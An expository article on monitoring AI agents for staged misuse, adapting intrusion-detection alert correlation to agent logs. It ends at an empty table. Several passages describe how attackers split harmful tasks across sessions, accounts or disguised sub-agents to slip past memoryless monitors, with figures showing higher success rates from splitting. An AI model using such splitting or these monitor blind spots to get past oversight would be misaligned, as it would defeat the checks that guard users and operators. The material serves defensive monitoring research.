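# Linking weak signals across AI agent activity to detect staged misuse

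## Staged misuse and the monitors that watch AI agents

Staged misuse of an AI agent means pursuing a harmful goal through several steps, each of which could pass as legitimate on its own. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can ask an agent to list the machines on a network, then to check some passwords, then to copy a database. They can make these requests hours apart, in separate conversations or from different accounts. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, includes a user who combines "individually permissible steps" across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful workflow.

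Computer security researchers faced a similar problem around 2000. Intrusion detection systems, which watch networks and computers for signs of attack, produce large numbers of minor warnings, and the traces of a careful intruder are scattered among them. Researchers responded by developing alert correlation, which links separate warnings that may belong to the same attack. In *A Systematic Survey on Multi-step Attack Detection*, Navarro, Deruyver and Parrend (2018) counted 119 methods for detecting attacks with several steps, many of which start from such warnings. Monitors for AI agents might be able to use these methods too.

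### The agent loop and what a monitor reads

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database client. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request such as "run this command". The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results in order.

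A monitor is a separate system that reads agent activity and scores, flags or blocks it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such classifiers alongside its Fable 5 model. When they detect a request in a risky area, a less capable model answers instead. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by which part of the trajectory it reads, how often it reads it, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The operator then picks a threshold, the score at which the monitor flags. A message-level monitor reads only the latest message, while a trajectory-level monitor reads the run so far.

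Most monitors keep no record of anything beyond the agent's current context, meaning the text in front of the model at that moment. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, define the standard monitor as a language model that judges this context. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, goes further and calls guardrails for agents memoryless, with each message judged in isolation, but that is too sweeping for the large developers. OpenAI, for example, can suspend a user or a whole organisation once suspicious activity in their traffic passes set thresholds, according to *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of its developer documentation. This requires some record of earlier requests. Such a record is limited, though, and if it counts only requests that already look suspicious, well-disguised steps will add little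 to it.

The short memory has practical causes. Each call to the model carries the conversation so far, so a monitor attached to the call automatically receives that trajectory but nothing else. Some customers also have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their data, and Bolin explains that Codex keeps every request self-contained partly to support these customers. A provider that stores nothing cannot compare today's request with last week's. Anthropic now requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable class of models, in part to catch attacks spread across many requests. OpenAI has previewed a different compromise, Private Safety Processing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, it analyses related activity automatically and returns limited safety signals without revealing prompts or responses.

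The amount of computation matters too. Brown and colleagues point out that if a monitor compares each new request with every earlier transcript, the work per request grows in proportion to the number of transcripts and has to finish while the user waits.

Even one trajectory can be too long for a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the program replaces the history with a shorter version. A monitor that reads only the current prompt may then miss the same details as the agent.

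### A theft in four steps and its benign twin

Suppose an agent has access to a company's computers, and a user asks it to map the network, then test some credentials, export a database table and upload a file to an outside server. Together these steps amount to data theft, though each is ordinary work on its own. Administrators map networks to draw up inventories, test old passwords to confirm they no longer work, export tables for the sales team and upload backups. Azarafrooz describes a similar case, in which one session lists files, the next reads a configuration file, another summarises the credentials in it and the last sends a "report" to an external address.

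Companies hire security testers to attack them, and an authorised tester may give the agent the same four requests used in the theft, in the same order, ending with an upload that proves data could be taken out of the company. A monitor may be unable to tell the test from the theft, however closely it reads the steps, because the difference is whether the company gave permission, and the log doesn't show that. A user's claim to have permission is poor evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a 2025 campaign in which attackers using Claude Code posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests.

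A service therefore has to learn about permission some other way. OpenAI reviews applicants for a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber and ties each approval to a particular person or service, organisation and model. It also acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Approval identifies the tester but not the machines they may attack, because the programme does not set the scope of an engagement. An approved tester who strays from the client's network onto someone else's would still look legitimate.

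The twin also matters when evaluating monitors. Azarafrooz ties every test scenario to one of seven written policies that state what the agent may and may not do, so "violation" has a fixed meaning. Azarafrooz also reports false alarms on realistic look-alikes separately from those on plainly innocent traffic. A monitor tested only on plainly innocent traffic would seem better than it is.

### Where the stages can lie

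The four requests may all arrive within one trajectory. A single record then contains the whole theft, and a monitor needs only a memory that covers the whole run. Detection can still be difficult, since the incriminating steps may be few and far apart. The attacks that Pramod and colleagues use have between three and thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven, and a harder version adds harmless requests between them.

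A user can also spread the stages across several sessions of one account, asking for the network map on Monday and the credential test on Thursday. The agent starts Thursday's session with a blank context, but the user still has Monday's map and can paste in whatever the next step needs. The monitor therefore needs a file on each account, kept for as long as an attacker might wait between stages. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) builds this file as a list of the harmful components a user has obtained so far, such as a page that captures passwords or code that sends email.

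Isak and Dressman also measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task. They ran 1,080 attempts on nine models, with two goals, a phishing kit and a Molotov cocktail. An attempt counted as a success if it yielded at least half of the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the steps came in one prompt, 26% when they came as successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Refusals fell as the success rate rose. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, but an attacker can choose a model on which it works. The evidence is also limited because it covers only two goals.

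Finally, an attacker can spread the stages across several accounts, using one to ask for the map, another to test the credentials, and two more for the export and the upload. Each account's record then holds only one step, so per-account memory fails for the same reason that per-session memory did. Isak and Dressman set this case aside by assuming that the attacker stays within one user ID. Brown and colleagues address it with a version in which a supervising program holds the real plan and gives each sub-agent a narrow task, worded as routine engineering.

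A campaign is all the activity that one attacker directs at one goal, across any number of sessions or accounts. To detect a campaign spread over several accounts, a monitor needs a memory shared across all accounts. It also needs linkage, which is evidence for treating separate accounts as one actor, such as a shared internet address or target. Brown and colleagues rely on similarity in the content of the requests. Linkage can produce errors. A security firm whose four testers each have an account can look just like one attacker with four accounts. Strangers' activity might also match by chance, and the pool of possible matches is the service's entire user base.

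### Counting hits and false alarms

Each step of the theft is at best a weak signal, an observation that is somewhat more common in misuse than in ordinary use but not enough to act on alone. A monitor that combines weak signals will miss some misuse and flag some ordinary use, and a few standard measures describe these errors.

Suppose 10 of 100 runs are misuse and the other 90 are benign. The base rate, the share of all activity that is misuse, is 10%. A monitor scores every run from 1 to 10, and the operator considers two thresholds.

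| | Flag at 7 or above | Flag at 5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse runs flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Benign runs flagged, out of 90 | 9 | 18 |
| Recall (share of misuse flagged) | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate (share of benign runs flagged) | 10% | 20% |
| Precision (share of flagged runs that are misuse) | 8 of 17, or 47% | 9 of 27, or 33% |

The lower threshold catches one more attack and disturbs nine more innocent users. Choosing a threshold means weighing missed attacks against false alarms. Anthropic chose caution for Fable 5, accepting that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If nearly all sessions are benign, the false positive rate per session is at most about 5%.

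Precision depends on the base rate of misuse. Recall and the false positive rate do not, because recall is measured only on misuse runs and the false positive rate only on benign ones. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks, so they report recall at a false positive rate below 10% and avoid measures that depend on the base rate. Real base rates are presumably far below the one in ten used in the example, which would make precision lower as well.

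The same monitor can look good or bad depending on the unit of counting and whether late flags count. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but compute the false positive rate over single conversations. If the theft runs over four sessions and the monitor stops one, recall is 25% by session and 100% by campaign. Plain recall also counts a flag as a hit when it is raised after the upload has finished and the data are gone. Pramod and colleagues therefore give credit only for a flag raised between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the goal.

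### From alerts to an attack hypothesis

An alert is a record that a detector emits when an event matches a rule or scores above a threshold. Most events produce no alert. In the four-step theft, a monitor might emit only one, for the credential test.

An attack hypothesis is a proposed account of which events form one attack, in what order and towards what goal. For the theft, it might be that the user who mapped the network on Monday also tested these credentials on Thursday and is now exporting the customer table to steal it. The hypothesis includes events that raised no alert, and it gives the operator a reason to watch for the upload before it happens. It can also be wrong in more ways than an alert can, because the linked events may come from unrelated people, or from one person with an innocent goal, as in the authorised test. Navarro and colleagues add that an analyst may identify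 every step and still miss the strategy behind them.

Whether such hypotheses are worth building from agent activity depends on how many false alarms linking the signals produces, whether it still works when an attacker waits weeks between steps, whether it can run over the traffic of a service with millions of users, and how similar methods have performed in practice.

Different forms of evidence on this topic deserve different kinds of trust. Theorists can calculate or prove limits that no engineering can overcome, such as the highest precision possible at a given base rate and error rate. These limits hold only under certain assumptions, and the behavior of real attackers may not fit them.

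In a controlled experiment, the researchers know which runs are misuse, so they can measure recall exactly and compare monitors on identical traffic. They usually also choose the attacks and the proportion of benign runs. Azarafrooz states that a score on the benchmark supports no claim about absolute rates in production. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overstate safety, because no list of harms is complete and real adversaries can be more inventive than the test writers.

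Records from working networks reflect real base rates and come from settings where each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. They are a poor basis for measuring recall, since nobody can count the intrusions that went unnoticed. Much of the data is also closed to outside researchers, and findings about network alerts may not apply to agents.

Case reports by AI companies establish that an attack happened and sometimes how it was detected. They cover only attackers who were caught and whom the company chose to write about, so they can't be used to estimate rates. Each report also covers only activity on the company's own service. Anthropic, for example, notes that it could see only the attackers' use of Claude, which leaves out anything they did with other tools.

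## How intrusion detection turns alerts into an attack hypothesis

Intrusion detection systems judge events one at a time, so the alerts from a single break-in arrive unconnected. They are mixed with alerts about harmless traffic and about attacks that could not have worked, such as a worm written for Microsoft's web server that hits a Linux machine running a different one. To form an attack hypothesis, a program needs a reason to link two alerts, and that reason largely determines what kind of mistakes the program makes. Researchers have tried linking alerts when they look alike, when they fit a familiar sequence, when the earlier attack makes the later one possible, or when data passed from one attack to the other.

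### Joining alerts that look alike

*Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (Valdes and Skinner, 2001) describes a system from the research institute SRI International that links alerts by similarity. The system keeps a list of "meta alerts", each a group of alerts it has already linked. It compares each new alert with every meta alert, feature by feature. The features include the attack's source address, the targeted machines and ports (numbered entry points on a machine), the class of attack, the user and the time. The system compares only features that both the new alert and the meta alert have, since a sensor on the network cannot report everything that a sensor on a computer can.

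Each feature gets a similarity score between 0 and 1. For lists of machines or ports, the score is roughly the share of the shorter list that also appears in the longer one. Two different source addresses still score high if they seem to lie in the same subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses. Similarity in time drops to 0.5 once the alerts are more than an hour apart. For attack classes, the scores come from a table that Valdes and Skinner filled in using their own judgement of how plausibly one class leads to another. A probe followed by a privilege violation scores 0.6, while the reverse order scores 0.2, because a break-in is more likely to follow a probe than to precede it.

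Related alerts will not match on everything. Someone who floods a machine with connection requests often forges the source address, and someone who sweeps a network aims at a different machine each time. The system therefore gives each feature an expectation of similarity, also between 0 and 1, which expresses how well the feature ought to match if the two alerts really were related. These expectations serve as weights in an average:

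SIM(X, Y) = Σⱼ Eⱼ · SIM(Xⱼ, Yⱼ) / Σⱼ Eⱼ

Here X is an existing bundle, Y is the new alert, j indexes the features they share, and Eⱼ is the expectation for feature j.

Suppose the first two steps of the four-step theft, the network map on Monday and the credential test on Thursday, each raised an alert. The calculation below uses invented but plausible numbers.

| Feature | Similarity | Expectation | Product |
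|---|---|---|---|
| Source address (same subnet) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Target (one of the mapped machines) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Attack class | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Time (three days apart) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 2.6 | 2.12 |

The overall similarity is 2.12 / 2.6, or 0.82. If the operator's threshold is 0.7, the credential test joins Monday's bundle. If the test had come from an unrelated network, the source address similarity would be 0 and the overall similarity would fall to 0.54.

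An average can let good matches on minor features outweigh a bad match on an important one, so the operator can also set a minimum similarity for any feature. If the similarity of a shared feature falls below its minimum, the overall similarity becomes zero. An alert joins the most similar bundle above the threshold, or starts a new bundle if none is above it.

An operator can run the same program several times, changing these settings each time. With strict settings for sensor, attack class and addresses, the program groups repeated reports of one action. When alerts no longer have to come from the same sensor, it merges different sensors' reports of one incident. Relaxing the attack class as well lets it join incidents into a multi-stage attack. In this last run, the program also keeps a list of the attacker's machines. When an alert indicates that an intruder has probably taken control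 of a computer, the program adds that computer's address to the list, so that attacks launched from inside the network can match the bundle too.

Valdes and Skinner tried the method on three weeks of live traffic, in which a sensor processed more than 200,000 sessions and produced 4,439 alerts. The program grouped these into 604 bundles. One bundle contained a stealthy port sweep that lasted nearly six days, in which two neighbouring source addresses made a few connections at a time to eleven machines. This suggests that matching alerts by similarity can link slow activity, as long as the program doesn't require the alerts to be close together in time.

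They also simulated an attack on a small e-commerce site. The attack lasted about 15 minutes and produced more than 1,000 alerts, most of them about file uploads that the site allowed. Grouping repeated alerts reduced the total to about sixty. Further passes combined the scan, the mail server break-in and the intruder's move to a more important machine into one report.

These results measure how much less an analyst has to read, but Valdes and Skinner do not report how many of the 604 bundles mixed unrelated alerts or how many attacks were split between bundles. The size of the reduction is also unclear, because the counts imply 86% while their summary puts the live reduction at one-half to two-thirds.

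Comparing alerts in this way leads to predictable errors. It will make two strangers look like one attacker if they rent machines from the same hosting company and look for the same weakness, and it may split a single attacker who changes networks between steps into two. An authorised security tester who maps the network and then tries passwords produces the same group of alerts as an attacker, because the comparison doesn't consider whether the activity was permitted.

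### A pipeline with ten components

*A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (2004) breaks correlation into a series of smaller tasks. Valeur, Vigna and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built a pipeline of ten components and measured the effect of each on up to seven data sets. Researchers had previously usually evaluated such tools as a whole, so nobody could tell which components produced the results.

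The example used to explain the pipeline produces seven alerts. Two network sensors each report a scan of a Linux machine. During the scan, an unrelated worm tries an exploit for Microsoft's web server on the same machine, which adds a third alert. The attacker then breaks in through the Apache web server, and a network sensor and a sensor reading Apache's logs each report it. Finally, the attacker runs an exploit twice to become administrator, succeeding the second time, which produces the last two alerts.

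The first two components only prepare the data. Normalisation converts all alerts to one format with one set of attack names. Preprocessing fills in missing times and addresses, and labels each alert by type, such as reconnaissance, break-in or escalation of privileges.

Fusion then merges the two reports of the scan because different sensors made them within two seconds of each other. Verification tests whether the target is vulnerable to each attack, and it sets aside the worm alert because the machine does not run Microsoft's server. Thread reconstruction joins alerts with the same source and target that arrive within 120 seconds of each other. Here it links the scan to the break-in and connects the two attempts to become administrator. Session reconstruction adds the alert from Apache's logs because a database records that Apache listens on the port the attacker used. Focus recognition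 looks for one machine attacking many or many attacking one, and finds neither.

The multistep component compares the result with two templates written by an expert. The first, which matches, describes a scan followed by a break-in and an escalation. The second describes "island-hopping", in which the victim of one attack becomes the source of the next. The last two components check whether the attack has made other services fail and rank the report by the importance of the machine. An administrator sees one high-priority report instead of seven alerts.

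How much each component achieved depended heavily on the data.

| Component | Strong result | Weak or missing result |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 28% fewer alerts at the Defcon 9 hacking contest, where two sensors saw the traffic between teams | None on two data sets with a single sensor |
| Verification | 97.3% and 96.5% of alerts on two decoy machines marked as failed attacks | No test possible on the recorded data sets, whose machines were no longer available |
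| Thread reconstruction | 99% fewer alerts in a student contest with much password guessing | Far less on data from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with more focused attacks |
| Focus recognition | Large reductions where there were floods or wide scans | Less on the decoy network, which had only two machines |
| Multistep correlation | Six attacks found in the Lincoln Laboratory data from 2000 | No attacks found in three data sets |

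Most of the other components can only combine alerts, but the verification component can tell an attempted attack from a successful one. To test it, Valeur and colleagues exposed a Linux machine and a Windows machine to the internet for ten days and collected about 260,000 alerts. For each alert, the program looked for a matching script from a vulnerability scanner and ran it against the target. It had scripts for 553 of the 642 types of attack that occurred. Verification works only if the monitor can examine the target soon after the attack. If a script wrongly reports that a machine is not vulnerable, a real break-in is recorded as a failed one and given less weight from then on.

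More generally, errors early in a pipeline affect the later stages. On the Lincoln Laboratory data, the multistep component found six attacks when preprocessing had labelled the alerts and none without those labels. On data from an Air Force network it found none, apparently because the exported scan alerts lacked the addresses of the scanned machines.

Valeur and colleagues could not measure each component's accuracy because no data set listed which alerts belonged together. They inspected the output by hand and found it consistent with the written descriptions of the attacks, where these existed. The reduction rates don't measure accuracy, since a component that discarded every alert would score 100%. Of the seven data sets, only the Air Force data came from an ordinary working network, and as far as they knew it contained no successful attacks.

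Both templates expire after 20 minutes without a related alert, so a pause from Monday to Thursday would defeat them. Any method with a fixed time window has this weakness. The templates also cover only sequences that somebody has thought to write down.

### Joining an attack to what made it possible

Peng Ning's group at North Carolina State University described each type of attack separately, by what it needs and what it may achieve, instead of writing down whole sequences. A program then worked out which attacks could follow which. *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation Based on Prerequisites and Consequences* (2002), a master's thesis by Cui, a member of the group, sets out the definitions and tests them.

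An alert type is a triple (fact, prerequisite, consequence). The fact is a set of attribute names, such as the victim's address and port. The prerequisite is a logical formula that must be true for the attack to succeed. The consequence is a set of statements that may become true if it does. One example is an attack on sadmind, a remote administration service, in which the attacker sends more data than the program has room for and so takes control of the machine:

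- fact: {VictimIP, VictimPort}
- prerequisite: ExistHost(VictimIP) ∧ VulnerableSadmind(VictimIP)
- consequence: {GainRootAccess(VictimIP)}

When a sensor reports such an attack on the machine 152.1.19.5, the program puts this address in place of VictimIP. Write P(h) for the set of individual conditions in the prerequisite of alert h, and C(h) for the set of its possible consequences. Alert h₁ *prepares for* alert h₂ if there is a condition p in P(h₂) and a subset C of C(h₁) such that

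- the statements in C together imply p, and
- c.end_time < p.begin_time for every c in C.

This means the earlier attack may have supplied something the later one needed, and it finished before the later one began. The program draws an arrow from h₁ to h₂ whenever this holds, and the resulting graph is the attack hypothesis. Cui's small example has four alerts, listed here with their conditions in plain words.

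| Alert | What it needs | What it may achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Address sweep | Nothing | The attacker knows the machine exists |
| Sadmind ping | The machine exists | The attacker knows its sadmind service is vulnerable |
| Sadmind overflow | The machine exists and its sadmind service is vulnerable | The attacker has full control |
| Flooding program starts | The attacker has full control | The machine can join an attack on others |

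The main path is address sweep → sadmind ping → sadmind overflow → flooding program. A fourth arrow runs directly from the sweep to the overflow, because the overflow also requires the machine to exist. If the ping and the overflow had targeted different machines, the addresses in their conditions would differ and no arrow would connect them.

One matching condition is enough to link two alerts, even when the later attack needs several. Cui's reasons are that an attacker may have learned about the vulnerable service from an employee, a sensor may have missed the step that revealed it, and checking every combination of earlier alerts would take too much computation. An alert's consequences are only possible ones, because a network sensor usually cannot tell whether an exploit worked. These choices keep an attack's alerts linked when some are missing, but they also make it easier to link a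 false alert to the attack.

Cui tested the method on recordings that Lincoln Laboratory made in 2000 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The recordings cover two staged attacks, in each of which an intruder breaks into several machines and uses them to flood an outside server with traffic. The second intruder is somewhat more sophisticated. Each attack has one recording from the inner network and one from the DMZ, the outward-facing part. Cui ran a commercial detector, RealSecure, on all four recordings and then discarded every alert that the method did not link to another. Cui reports the share of alerts that are false, called the "false alert rate"; the table instead gives precision, the share that are true.

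| Recording | Alerts | Precision | Share of attack actions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, DMZ | 891 → 57 | 6.4% → 94.7% | 57.3% → 56.2% |
| First attack, inner network | 922 → 44 | 4.8% → 93.2% | 61.7% → 60.0% |
| Second attack, DMZ | 425 → 5 | 1.4% → 60.0% | 57.1% → 42.9% |
| Second attack, inner network | 489 → 13 | 3.3% → 76.9% | 80.0% → 66.7% |

For the first attack, linking removed nearly all the false alerts but also lost one detected action in each recording. The second attack left fewer traces, and precision after linking was lower. Linking also lost a larger share of the detected actions, one of four in the DMZ and two of twelve on the inner network. These recordings contain only 7 and 15 observable attack actions, so a single action changes the percentages a lot. Cui warns against simply deleting unlinked alerts, because an attack may have only one step or only one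 visible step.

The graph for the inner network in the first attack includes false alerts and leaves out a real one. Three of its 44 alerts are false. Two concern an attack on a mail server that never happened, and one concerns a query to a file server. The program linked them to the attack because an intruder could have used such steps to get in or to learn about the machine. The graph omits the intruder's login by telnet, an old tool for controlling a computer remotely. RealSecure raised an alert for the login, but Cui's program could not distinguish it from an ordinary user's login. In the second attack, all the related alerts that the method failed to link came from telnet sessions.

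A link of this kind therefore means only that one action could have enabled another. Mapping a network makes a password test possible for an administrator as well as for a thief. Someone who logs in normally with a stolen password may not need any exploit that the program would recognise.

Large volumes of alerts can also produce graphs too big for a person to read. Cui ran the program on traffic from the Defcon 8 hacking contest, which produced 65,054 alerts. The program linked 15% of them, and the largest graph had 2,940 alerts and 25,321 arrows. Merging alerts of the same type reduced that graph to 77 nodes. Nobody knew which of the contest's alerts belonged to the same attack, so this run can't be used to measure accuracy.

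Valeur and colleagues object that methods of this kind assume, without experimental support, that alerts are relevant and that attacks trigger more than one of them. They argue that false alerts can produce whole attack histories that never occurred. Cui's results partly address this, since the links filtered out most of RealSecure's false alerts. But the traffic was staged and suited the method, because each step visibly prepared for the next. Valeur and colleagues also point out that somebody has to define the conditions for every type of alert by hand, which is still true.

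### Guessing the attacks that sensors missed

A chain of preconditions breaks when sensors miss a step in the middle. If no sensor reports the sadmind overflow, the earlier ping and the intruder's later commands end up in separate graphs. Ning, Xu and colleagues (2004), in *Building Attack Scenarios through Integration of Complementary Alert Correlation Methods*, try to reconnect such graphs by guessing which steps were missed.

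Their program considers joining two graphs if they contain alerts that a similarity method would group together. It then checks a map of all the known attack types, which has an arrow from one type to another wherever the first can supply something the second needs. Suppose one graph ends with a port scan and the other begins with rsh, a command that runs programs on a remote machine. If the map shows two routes from the scan to rsh, one through an attack on a mail server and one through an attack on a file-transfer (FTP) server, the program keeps both as hypotheses.

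The program next compares addresses. On either route, the scanned machine must be the source or destination of the rsh command, or the hypothesis fails. Ning and colleagues prove that any two alerts that are truly related in this indirect way satisfy at least one of the address conditions their algorithm derives. So if the map of attack types is right, the check never rejects a true link, though it may accept false ones.

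The program then checks the surviving guesses against the raw traffic logs for the period between the two alerts. For example, it rejects a guess that someone attacked a machine's FTP server if the logs contain no FTP traffic to that machine. If they do contain FTP traffic, the attack remains possible but unconfirmed. Finally, the program merges guesses of the same type whose addresses agree and whose possible times overlap.

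To test this, Ning and colleagues took RealSecure's alerts for the first DARPA attack and deleted every report of the sadmind overflow, the step that let the intruder in. On the inner network, the program produced about 300 guesses, which it merged into 16. Three correctly placed the missing overflows. Two were wrong, an attack on a web server and an upload by FTP. The other eleven were extra rsh commands that the program could not merge with existing alerts. On the DMZ recording, it again placed three overflows correctly and wrongly added one attack on a web server.

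The test favored the program because its knowledge base still included the deleted type of attack, which gave it a candidate to fill the gap. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the technique fails if every attack in the sequence is unknown, and they call their evaluation preliminary. An analyst still had to do part of the check against the logs. Reading every record between two alerts is slow when the alerts are far apart, so the researchers consider this step better suited to investigations after the fact than to live monitoring.

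Noel, Robertson and Jajodia (2004) point out in *Correlating Intrusion Events and Building Attack Scenarios Through Attack Graph Distances* that a program that knows about attacks in general, but not about the actual network's weaknesses, can propose missing steps that were impossible there. They scan the network beforehand and compute an attack graph, which shows every exploit that would work on it and which exploits make others possible. When two alerts arrive, the program looks up their distance, which is the smallest number of steps from one exploit to the other. A distance of 1 means the exploits are adjacent, while a distance of 2 implies one missed step, which the program can identify from the graph.

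The program takes the inverse of each distance, xₖ = 1/dₖ, so that a higher number means a closer link. It then smooths the sequence, so that one missed alert does not cut an attack in two:

x̄ₖ = α·x̄ₖ₋₁ + (1 − α)·xₖ

In one of their experiments eight events arrive in a row, with α = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.6.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the previous event | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
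| Inverse distance | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Smoothed value | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Only event 5 falls below the threshold, so the program reports two attacks, events 1 to 4 and events 6 to 8. Without smoothing, events 3 and 7 would also fall below the threshold, and the two attacks would split into four fragments. With too much smoothing, all eight events would merge into one attack.

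In a larger test, Noel and colleagues injected 10,000 events into a network of nine victim machines and correctly separated the multi-step attacks from the isolated events, taking about 24 milliseconds per event. They designed the network and the attacks themselves. The approach needs a complete, up-to-date list of weaknesses, and an event that matches no known weakness stays isolated.

### Following the data from one step to the next

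All these methods use descriptions of two events to infer a connection between them. An operating system can directly record which programs started other programs, wrote particular files or opened particular network connections. A provenance graph combines these records. Its nodes are items such as processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its arrows show which way information passed between them.

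*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018 preprint; final version 2019) uses a provenance graph to detect long and careful intrusions, which security researchers call advanced persistent threats. It matches events in the graph against rules for seven stages of an attack: initial compromise, establishing a foothold, gaining privileges, exploring the system, moving to other machines, completing the mission and cleaning up. Most rules include a condition on information flow. For example, reading a sensitive file counts as exploration only if information has flowed to the process reading it from a process that HOLMES has already flagged as compromised. Sending data to an outside address counts as completing the mission only if there is a flow from both an earlier compromise and earlier exploration.

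These conditions filter out so many events that HOLMES found only 86 suspicious steps in a five-day log of about 3 million. The links also do not depend on how much time passes, so HOLMES can connect two steps even when the attacker waits between them.

Information flow can also connect innocent activity to an attack. Suppose an intruder controls a web server, the server writes a line to its error log, and an administrator later displays the log with the program cat. Information has passed from the intruder to cat, though the administrator did nothing wrong. HOLMES measures the strength of such a link by its "path factor", the smallest number of separate programs that an attacker would have to compromise to control the whole path. If the compromised server starts another program, the path factor is 1, since whoever controls the parent controls the child. For the path to cat it is 2, because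 the attacker would need a further exploit for cat. The rules ignore links whose path factor exceeds a limit, which was 3 in the tests, so the link to cat could still count.

A second filter in HOLMES learns which rules normal programs trigger and how much data they move. For example, a web server reads the system's password file once when it starts, so the filter learns to ignore that match. If the server later reads considerably more from the file than it did during the filter's training, the match counts again.

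Each group of linked steps then receives a score. For stage i, the system takes the most severe step it has found and converts its severity to a number Sᵢ: 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage with no matching step gets 1. The score is a product in which each severity has a weight wᵢ as its exponent, and the system raises an alarm if it reaches a threshold τ:

S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇ ≥ τ

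The weights in the tests rose from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last, so later stages counted slightly more. In the first test scenario, a user visits a malicious website using an outdated version of Firefox.

| Stage | What happened | Sᵢ | wᵢ | Sᵢ^wᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise | A file from the site arrived and ran | 10 | 1.1 | 12.59 |
| Foothold | It contacted the attacker's server and opened a command line | 6 | 1.2 | 8.59 |
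| Gaining privileges | No match | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Exploring | The attacker ran commands that identify the user and the system | 8 | 1.4 | 18.38 |
| Moving to other machines | No match | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Completing the mission | Data went to the attacker's server | 8 | 1.6 | 27.86 |
| Cleaning up | The attacker deleted the file | 6 | 1.7 | 21.03 |

The product, computed without rounding, is about 1,163,881, compared with 55,342 without the clean-up. A single low-severity match in the first stage, which is typical of harmless activity, scores about 2.1. Multiplication produces a high score when several moderate signals fall in different stages, while ten matches in the same stage score no higher than the most severe of them. Milajerdi and colleagues also tried several kinds of sums on training data and found that the weighted product best separated attacks from harmless activity.

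### How HOLMES performed

In the main test, a professional red team carried out nine attack scenarios on seven computers running Linux, Windows and FreeBSD. The logs covered 20 days in total, and the attacks made up less than 0.001% of the data. HOLMES learned normal behaviour from four days of harmless activity. Harmless groups of steps scored at most 338. The lowest-scoring attack, which was incomplete and did no harm, scored 608, and the next lowest scored 25,162.

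Any threshold between 338 and 608 gives perfect precision and recall on these data. But Milajerdi and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores, so the result shows that attacks and harmless activity can be separated in these data, not how well the system would detect new attacks. The wide gap between the scores of harmless activity and those of attacks that ran to completion is better evidence, though it comes from only nine scenarios.

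The researchers then ran HOLMES live for two weeks on a simulated company network with web, email and file servers. This time they fixed all the settings beforehand and did not know what the red team would do or when. To set the threshold, they converted the earlier range to an average severity per stage, took the midpoint, 2.09, and scaled it up to include movement between machines, which the first test had left out. This gave a threshold of 1,378. The incomplete attack from the first test scored 608, so it would have fallen below the new threshold.

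Milajerdi and colleagues noticed no missed attacks in the live exercise, but they report some false alarms, without giving a rate. These occurred when system administrators logged in remotely over SSH from addresses that HOLMES classed as untrusted. HOLMES treated the login as a possible compromise and then added up the severity of everything the administrator did. As in the four-step theft, information flowed from one step to the next, but here the person was authorized. Milajerdi and colleagues propose a special rule to stop programs started through an authenticated login from inheriting its untrusted status. Such a rule would presumably also help an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. In a further two weeks of harmless activity, HOLMES raised no false alarms.

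All of this evidence comes from exercises in one DARPA programme, and the attacks followed the stages the system looks for. Later re-tests of provenance-based detectors on other data are therefore important.

Memory limits how much history HOLMES can use. It keeps the provenance graph in main memory, and memory use grew almost in proportion to the number of events. The test machine had eight processor cores and 150 GB of memory. Milajerdi and colleagues extrapolate that its processor could handle hundreds of computers, but monitoring more computers leaves room for fewer days of history. Although the method sets no time window, an attacker could therefore wait between steps until the earlier ones no longer fit in memory.

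An attacker can also try to leave no path to follow. HOLMES tracks only information flows that the operating system records, so it may miss a flow that takes another route. An attacker who enters a network at two separate points and keeps the intrusions apart leaves two unconnected graphs, each with its own score. Milajerdi and colleagues concede that joining them might take additional analysis.

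## What carries over from network alerts to agent logs

### The theft as a graph of tool calls

Peng Ning's group designed the prerequisite model for network attacks, but it can also describe tool calls. The table applies it to the four-step theft, with an invented database server called db-7.

| Tool call | What it needs | What it may achieve |
|---|---|---|
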